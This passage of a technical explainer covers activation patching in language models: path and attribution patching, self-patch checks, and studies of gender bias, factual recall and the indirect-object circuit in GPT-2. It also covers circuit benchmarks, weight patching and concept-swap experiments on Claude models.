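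An earlier variant, causal tracing, creates the corrupted input by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing those words with others where possible, because such noise was not part of the model's training.

### From whole layers to single neurons

A patch can replace the entire residual stream at one position, the output of one attention layer or MLP, the output of a single head, or a single neuron. For example, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) replaced one head's output at one position, before it was multiplied by the head's final matrix. Nothing else was overwritten, so later components ran normally and responded to the change.

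Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream and moving on to smaller parts, since each patched run tests only one replacement. The table gives the number of patched runs for a ten-token prompt on GPT-2, which has 12 blocks with 12 heads each.

| What each patch replaces, at one position | Patched runs per prompt pair |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after a block | 120 |
| Output of an attention layer or MLP | 240 |
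| Output of a head | 1,440 |
| A neuron | 368,640 |

The clean and corrupted runs add two per pair, and averaging over 100 pairs takes 100 times as many runs as testing one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Even for a coarse sweep, Nadaf needed about 30 minutes on one GPU to patch the 64 attention and MLP layers of an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

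Researchers can also patch several layers at once, but the joint effect may exceed the sum of the separate ones. Zhang and Nanda found that for MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring layers together was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak from adding up single-layer effects. Part of the effect may depend on the layers acting together, so a high score for the group doesn't mean that the middle layer is important by itself.

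Because the residual stream is a sum, one can also measure how much each layer directly adds to the output, which takes much less compute than patching. Nadaf found that this took about 10 seconds per pair but didn't predict the effects of patching. On one pair of answers, the last MLP directly added the most to the reward, 5.6 units, yet noising it had almost no effect. Noising the first MLP changed the reward by 30.3 units, although its direct contribution was unremarkable. Across three pairs and two reward models, the rank correlation between direct contribution and patching effect ranged from −0.45 to 0.13.

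Six comparisons are too few for a precise estimate, but a discrepancy makes sense. The direct contribution leaves out the effect a component's output has through later layers, and every later layer can use the first MLP's output.

### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the replaced activation. Path patching limits the change to one connection. To patch the direct path from component A to a later component B, the researcher changes only the copy of the residual stream that B reads:

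$$x_B' = x_B - a + a'$$

Here $x_B$ is B's original input, $a$ is A's output in the current run, and $a'$ is A's output saved from the other run. Because the stream is a sum, subtracting $a$ and adding $a'$ replaces A's contribution without changing the others. All other components still receive $a$, though those after B respond to any change in B's output.

Patching individual paths can distinguish two structures that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B takes A's contribution as input and strengthens or weakens it. Patching A or B changes the output in both cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output changes it only in the second.

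In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, path patching can show which inputs each component uses. Denoising the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore "Prize". A researcher who instead noises everything the circuit doesn't need has to leave both of those paths clean, as well as the path from the head to the neuron.

According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers used path patching to find a circuit in GPT-2, and later work extended the method to any number of paths. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so testing all of them takes even more computation than testing each component.

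### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches without running them. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference changes with each activation. For denoising, the estimated change in logit difference is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left. \frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial a} \right|_{a = a_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

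The first factor is how far the patch would move the activation, and the second is the slope at the starting point. This is a first-order approximation, so it assumes the slope stays constant over that distance. For noising, the clean and corrupted activations swap places, and the slope comes from the clean run.

One backward pass, the calculation that computes gradients during training, gives the slopes for every activation at once. Each prompt pair therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the researcher tests. In the GPT-2 example, these three passes replace 368,640 patched runs.

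Attribution patching's estimate fails when the slope changes between the clean and corrupted activations. Suppose the logit difference equals $\text{ReLU}(a - 1)$, where $a$ is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Denoising raises the logit difference from 0 to 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the predicted increase is 0. Noising lowers the logit difference by 2, but the slope at 3 is 1, so the predicted drop is 3.

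Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention, where a head gives nearly all its weight to one position. A small change in a query or key then hardly affects the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, even though the full patch may redirect the head to another position. To fix this, they recalculate the attention weights exactly for the patched query or key and use the gradient only for later steps. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

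The other reason is that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 10 directly but lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component looks unimportant. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They call the method with both corrections AtP*.

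Researchers use these estimates to decide which components to patch first. Patching those components then shows which effects were overestimated. Components with underestimated effects are harder to find because they may rank too low to be patched. Patching random groups of the remaining components can put a statistical upper bound on the size of a missed effect.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the model and task. For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between estimated and true effects ($R^2$ = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the true effects. A later variant averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this helps when the gradient at the starting point is nearly zero.

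Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The average error for the five components with the largest true effects varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch, and the curvature at the patched component was a poor guide to it.

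Their correction adds a second-order term, which accounts for the change in slope:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. On Llama 3.1 8B, the correction reduced the error from 20% to 8% for sentences like the one about John and Mary, but only from 53% to 51% for factual prompts. On a smaller model, Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the John-and-Mary task from 22% to 47%, because the patches moved the activations too far for the approximation to hold. Splitting the correction into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

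An added term that is large relative to the first estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. Zhang and Wang suggest checking components where the ratio of the two exceeds 0.3. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest effect when measured with real patches, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its ratio was 1.32, so this check would have flagged it.

### What a patch leaves behind

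Patching doesn't change the weights, so once the researcher removes the hook, the same prompt should give the original result again. Nadaf's library removes its hooks even if the code stops with an error, so a failed experiment can't affect the next one.

Generating longer text needs more care because the hook stays attached for many runs. The software saves time by processing the whole prompt in the first run and then only one new token per run, reusing stored results for the earlier tokens. A hook that isn't limited to the prompt would also replace each new token's activation with the saved prompt activation. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) avoided this by changing activations only while the model processed the prompt, though the new tokens still depended on the patched prompt.

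A basic check on the code is the self-patch, in which the researcher replaces an activation with the one saved from an identical run. Since the old and new values are the same, the output should not move. With TransformerLens and a model already loaded, the patch and its checks could look like this:

```python
clean = "The Colosseum is in"
corrupted = "The Louvre is in"
point = "blocks.6.hook_resid_post"

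def patch_from(cache):
    def replace(activation, hook):
        activation[:, -1] = cache[point][:, -1]
        return activation
    return replace

with torch.no_grad():
    _, clean_cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)
    before, own_cache = model.run_with_cache(corrupted)
    patched = model.run_with_hooks(
        corrupted, fwd_hooks=[(point, patch_from(clean_cache))])
    self_patched = model.run_with_hooks(
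        corrupted, fwd_hooks=[(point, patch_from(own_cache))])
    after = model(corrupted)

print(torch.equal(before, self_patched))  # should be True
print(torch.equal(before, after))         # should be True
print(torch.equal(before, patched))       # should be False
```

The self-patch can reveal that the code writes to the wrong position or rounds the saved values. The unpatched run at the end can reveal a hook that is still attached. A hook that never runs would pass both checks, but the third comparison guards against this. A stricter test is to replace the residual stream at the last token after the final block with its value from the clean run. The patched run should then give the clean run's next-token prediction, because nothing after that point depends on the original prompt. In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, patching in the final layer's activations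 from another run reproduced that run's output.

In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) ran both checks on nine mixture-of-experts models, in which a router selects a few of many MLPs to process each token. The models had to judge whether a step in a worked solution was correct. Self-patches changed no verdicts, and unpatched reruns gave exactly the same scores. But four of the nine models gave different scores on the same inputs when the researchers repeated the unpatched runs in a later experiment. They did not find the cause. Accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, but this is a reason to collect the original and patched outputs in the same session, where rounding noise is less likely to differ.

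Passing a self-patch test shows that the code works, but other controls are needed to test whether the effect of a real patch comes from the information the researcher had in mind. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* compares each patch with one that uses activations from a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens, and with one that replaces randomly chosen heads.

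Du and colleagues replaced the routers' scores throughout a solution step with those from another version of the solution. This changed 6% to 23% of verdicts, depending on the model. Random changes of the same size changed 3% to 11% of verdicts, so some of the effect came merely from disturbing the model.

They then kept the receiving solution fixed and compared the effect of patching in router scores from a correct step with that of patching in scores from an erroneous one. If the patch transferred information about correctness, the scores from the erroneous step should have made the model more likely to answer "incorrect". Only one of the nine models showed a clear average difference in that direction. Replacing the residual stream at a single layer produced such a difference in eight of the nine, so the test could detect one. Probes could distinguish correct steps from erroneous ones using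 the routers' scores in eight of the models. Patching those scores changed verdicts in all nine, but the changes rarely depended on whether the source step was correct.

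## What have patching experiments found in language models?

In the best-known patching experiments, from 2020 to 2023, researchers used GPT-2 and models of similar age to find where a model handles gender, facts about the world, or the names in a sentence. Later work disputed some of their conclusions. Researchers still use the same experimental designs, and sometimes the same prompts, on much newer models.

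### Gender in GPT-2

After the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" only 3.1%. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) looked for the parts of the model responsible for this difference. Mediation analysis separates a cause's direct effect from its effects through intermediate steps. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. In the model, the intermediate step is a neuron or an attention head.

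Their measure of bias, $y$, is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". It is 0.14 for the nurse prompt and 13.1 when "man" replaces "nurse". The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find how much of this passes through a component $z$, the researchers kept the nurse prompt but gave the component its activation from the run with "man":

$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{nurse}})} - 1$$

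This is activation patching. To measure the direct effect, they did the reverse, changing the prompt to "man" but keeping the component at its value from the nurse prompt.

The neuron experiments used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, patching 4% of the neurons at the profession word had as much effect as patching all of them. Of that 4%, 57% were in the word embeddings or the first layer. This is partly expected because the prompts differ only in the profession word, so replacing its whole embedding would be the same as changing the word.

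To test attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. They replaced a head's attention weights with those from the same sentence with "he" instead of "she". Replacing ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of replacing all of them, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. In a network with random weights, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads.

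Vig and colleagues also concluded that neurons reinforce one another, because the separate effects in GPT-2 small added up to only 4.0, but all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Some of this gap may come from measuring effects with a ratio. If ten neurons each doubled the ratio, each would have an effect of 1, but together they would multiply it by 1,024, for an effect of 1,023. Each would still add the same amount to the logit difference whether patched alone or with the others. The researchers report that their results held under other measures of bias, so the ratio may not explain the whole gap.

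The findings only partly carried over to other models. Two other models that predict the next word, Transformer-XL and XLNet, showed a similar concentration in a few heads. Results for BERT and its relatives were mixed, and none of the five other models had GPT-2's pattern across neurons. In any model, the patch may pick out neurons that the model needs to choose any pronoun correctly, because "man" is male by definition, whereas "nurse" is female only by stereotype.

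### Where GPT-2 recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) completes prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Using causal tracing, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", then restored activations from a run without the noise and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

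Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream just before the prediction recovered much of that loss, as expected. The new finding was that restoring it earlier, at the last token of the subject, also helped, recovering 8.7 points at layer 15. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

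They then restored the stream at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had no effect, which suggests that their contribution passed through the MLPs. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not make a similar difference.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject when the model processes its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested the proposal by rewriting the weights of one middle-layer MLP, using a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value $v$ for each key $k$. To store a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ that stands for the subject, it computes

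$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps keep other memories intact. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Unlike patching, this changes the model permanently.

On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. But ordinary training of a single layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited prompt is weak evidence about where the model had stored the fact. The better argument for ROME was that its edits also worked on rephrased prompts and left other facts unchanged.

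### Tracing does not show where to edit

If causal tracing reveals where a model stores a fact, editing the fact should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer.

Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing layers 4–9 successfully changed them.

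One reason for caution is that ROME left little variation for tracing to predict. At every tested layer except the last, its edits achieved, on average, more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. However, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when they edited the model on a prompt with a noised subject, the same kind of input that tracing uses.

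Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact builds up in the residual stream over many layers, and that a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing shows where information about the fact is present during a run, which need not be the best place to change the weights. ROME does work better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens, which supports Meng and colleagues' finding about token position, so the dispute is mainly about what tracing shows about layers.

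### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the most detailed of the early studies, was an attempt to explain an entire behaviour of GPT-2 small from input to output. The behaviour was the John-and-Mary task, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

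"Interpretability in the Wild: a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small" looked for a circuit, a subset of the model's components that carries out the task, by path patching backwards from the output. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names.

Patching each head's direct path to the logits identified three heads that strongly favoured "Mary". These heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. The researchers also calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers therefore called the three heads name movers.

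The next step identified four earlier heads that affected the name movers' queries. Patching these four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The four heads in turn depended on others that detect the repetition of "John". The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
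| Duplicate token | Attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition |
| Induction | Signals the same repetition, using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition | Makes the name movers attend less to "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the name movers fail |

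Further patches showed that the early heads (the duplicate token and induction heads) mainly transmit where the repeated name is, rather than which name it is. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with ones from sentences where the first "John" was in a different position, the logit difference dropped by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but not its position, the drop was less than 8% as large.

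Wang and colleagues tested how much of the behaviour the circuit could reproduce by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with an average from the sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. This figure covers only the attention heads, because the MLPs stayed in place. When the researchers removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

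The circuit did worse on a harder test of whether it was complete. If it contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model should damage both equally. This roughly held for randomly chosen heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found groups of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, nearly as large as the original logit difference. GPT-2 must therefore have ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

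Because the circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues also predicted that the model would make more errors if the other name was repeated too. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised how often the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

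### The same model, patched differently

Zhang and Nanda repeated parts of these experiments with other ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the result. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they compared adding random noise with replacing the subject, using 145 pairs of prompts. They reproduced the clear peak in MLP effects around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak hardly stood out when they replaced the subject. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

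The importance of the subject's last token also depended on these choices. To measure this, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of patching MLPs at that token over all layers and divided the result by the same sum for the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

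With noise as the corruption and the logit difference as the metric, the last token had a smaller total effect than the middle tokens. This weakens the evidence for a single, sharply defined site, though it doesn't refute the account of factual recall. Noise doesn't always exaggerate a peak. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, replacing the words gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

The experiments on the indirect object task corrupted the second "John" and patched one attention head at a time. The table shows how many of the known heads in each class the experiments found.

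| Corruption and measure | Name mover | Duplicate token | S-inhibition | Negative name mover | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced name, probability | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise, probability | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Replaced name, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

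No combination found them all. The name movers were easy to miss because of which word the researchers had corrupted. When they changed "Mary" and the first "John" instead, almost every method found all three.

Zhang and Nanda also looked for signs that noise produces off-distribution activations. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing a name kept this pattern, except that the two names switched roles. With noise, the heads split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully repaired the answer after a name was replaced, but only about half repaired it after noise. The noise had apparently damaged the mechanism as well as removed the information, though Zhang and Nanda describe this evidence as tentative.

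### Benchmarks for finding circuits

The indirect object task has become a standard test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it to study GPT-2 small's errors, partly because researchers can compare new results with the known circuit. But the task can't show whether an AI system is able to discover a circuit if the system already knows the published one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and lists particular heads, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley.

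To compare methods more systematically, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark that adds arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, and covers models up to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method ranks the model's components or connections by importance. The benchmark then keeps only the highest-ranked ones and patches all the others with activations from an altered prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

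$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does.

Mueller and colleagues calculate $f$ for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, then combine the results into two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. An $f$ of 1.5 improves the CPR but worsens the CMD, because the circuit favours the right answer more than the full model does. $f$ can exceed 1 when a method leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

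*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition based on this benchmark. The table gives some of the reference scores. The methods apply attribution patching to connections between components and differ in what they substitute for an activation and how they calculate the gradient.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 (CMD) | Indirect object, Llama (CMD) | Harder science questions, Llama (CMD) | Known circuit (AUROC) |
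|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Average activations | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Activations from altered prompts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Altered prompts, gradient averaged over several activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The last column comes from a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit for the indirect object task. AUROC measures how well each method ranked that circuit's connections above the rest. Methods that reproduced GPT-2's behaviour almost perfectly still made many mistakes about which connections belonged to the known circuit. The models differ, so the columns aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that a faithful circuit may not be the correct one.

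In the competition, averaging the rankings of several methods gave the highest CPR. One combination scored 2.43 on the indirect object task in GPT-2, so its circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model did. Another team did especially well on CMD by discarding connections that helped on some data samples and hurt on others.

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two methods. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares a new method, JuntaLearner, with an existing one, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits scored higher than the full model. JuntaLearner had the better (lower) CMD, averaging about 0.24 compared with 0.92 for MAttr.

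Both scores also depend on the assumption that there is one circuit to find. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticizes the usual methods for averaging importance over a whole dataset and returning a single circuit without checking whether the model processes all the examples in the same way. If the model used one mechanism for half the examples and another for the rest, the average would mix the two. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracts a circuit for each input before combining them, which makes it possible to measure how similar the circuits are.

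### Patching weights instead of activations

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) returned to the gap between where information has an effect and where the model's weights produce it. An attention head may look important under activation patching only because it collects signals from earlier components. The method compares a base model with a version trained further, in this case to follow instructions. The researchers copy the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the further-trained version into the base model, then measure how much this reduces the difference between the two models on the same input.

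A single next token says little about whether a model is following an instruction, so they measured an internal signal. They averaged the difference between the trained model's activations with and without an instruction, which gave a direction in the residual stream. With $F$ as the similarity between a model's activation and this direction, the effect of a component's weights is the average over inputs of

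$$E = \frac{F_{\text{base with copied weights}} - F_{\text{base}}}{F_{\text{trained}} - F_{\text{base}}}$$

This has the same form as the normalised effect of an activation patch. Testing every neuron would take too long, so they screened neurons with a gradient estimate, as in attribution patching.

The results suggest that components in early layers supply the signal, attention heads in the middle layers collect and route it, and later components turn it into a response. Activation patching could have shown that the middle heads are important, but not that the relevant weights were in earlier layers.

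Weight patching identifies only weights that differ between the two models, and its main measure is similarity to a chosen direction rather than success at following instructions. As an outside check, Sun and colleagues used the scores to decide which parts of several specialised models to combine, and this had the best average performance of the merging methods they compared. Unlike activation patching, weight patching changes the model's weights.

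### From spider to ant

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies interventions to much larger models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer "8", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

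The experiments use the Jacobian lens, a tool that gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream at each layer. With the directions for "spider" and "ant" as the two columns of a matrix $V$, the researchers calculated how much of each an activation $h$ contained and exchanged the two amounts:

$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which finds the mixture of the two directions closest to $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. The new values come from the same run rather than another one, so this resembles the edits to Othello-GPT more than ordinary patching.

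Making the swap at every token position changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6". The same kind of swap worked on 70% of 50 similar prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights aren't public. But Anthropic also released commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues and by Neel Nanda, whose commentary includes a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

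The researchers found that swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, which supports the view that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", swapping the animals might simply insert the new answer, but then both swaps should work at the same depth.

They also tested whether different computations use the same direction. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers differently, or the lens may have the wrong directions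 for them.

Another experiment compared the lens with probes. For 90 prompts, the researchers built a difference-of-means probe for the unspoken concept and split it into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it produced the intended answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder produced that answer 28% of the time, and only 6% of the time when the researchers also held the concept's lens directions at their original values. Most of what the probe captured therefore had little influence on the answer by itself.

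Even a concept that the lens can read may affect only some of the model's behaviour. Given a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as Spanish and named Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", it answered French and Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the lens could read the passage's language about equally well in all four tasks, but the swap reliably changed only the answers about the language and the author.

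## Does a patched run show how the model works when left alone?

A patched run doesn't necessarily show how the model works when left alone, because it combines activations from two prompts, and later layers may respond to the combination in a way they never do on an ordinary prompt. A patching result describes the ordinary model only if the model could have reached the patched state on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, point out that researchers often leave this assumption untested, even when they multiply a feature's strength by up to 15.

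### Mixing two ordinary activations

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that, on ordinary prompts, their values always lie inside a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, one prompt gives the point $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. A patch that takes the first neuron's value from the first prompt and the second neuron's value from the other produces $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

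$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

The patched activation is off-distribution, although each of its two values is ordinary. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes avoids this problem. In such a box, the values one neuron can take don't depend on the others.

Replacing the whole residual stream at one position avoids this kind of mixture, because the new vector comes intact from a real run. But the other positions still hold vectors from a different prompt, and later attention layers combine vectors from both prompts.

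Grant and colleagues also measured how far three methods move activations from natural ones in real language models. One method adds the average difference between two groups of activations. Another replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. The third is distributed alignment search, explained below. The researchers used the earth mover's distance, which is how far the points in one set would have to move, on average, to match another set. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. The methods' conclusions may still be right, since later layers may ignore the difference.

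### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues consider a divergence harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the divergence $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$. A divergence can be pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output when active.

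They illustrate this with a small network that answers "A" when the sum of three neurons is above zero, and "B" otherwise. One of the neurons computes

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This neuron is 0 for all four. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the class A average minus the class B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the neuron to 0.5 and leaves the other two at 0. The network now answers "A" only because this neuron is active, though it plays no part in recognising a real A.

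A patch can also have effects that the experiment misses. In an extended version of this network, the same patch produces "A" in some contexts and a third class, "C", in others. Testing only the first kind of context would make the patch look safe.

### Patching a single direction

Replacing a whole activation transfers everything that differs between the two prompts. To isolate one concept, researchers can replace only the part of the activation that lies along one direction, which is the simplest form of subspace patching. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, $h$ is the current activation and $h_s$ is the one saved from the other run, the patched activation is

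$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h)\, v$$

The patched activation now matches the other run along $v$ and is unchanged in every direction perpendicular to $v$. To patch several mutually perpendicular directions at once, the researcher makes them the columns of a matrix $V$ and uses $h' = h + VV^\top(h_s - h)$.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the directions by training. It patches many pairs of prompts and adjusts $V$ by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, to minimise

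$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p(c_k \mid x_k, h'_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the input, $h'_k$ is the patched activation and $c_k$ is the answer the model should give if the patch changes the intended concept. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs for which the patched model gives that answer. The loss does not require the model to use these directions on ordinary prompts.

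### A direction that works for the wrong reason

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use a network that copies its input to show how DAS can go wrong. The network turns the input $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and computes the output $2h_2 + h_3$. Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

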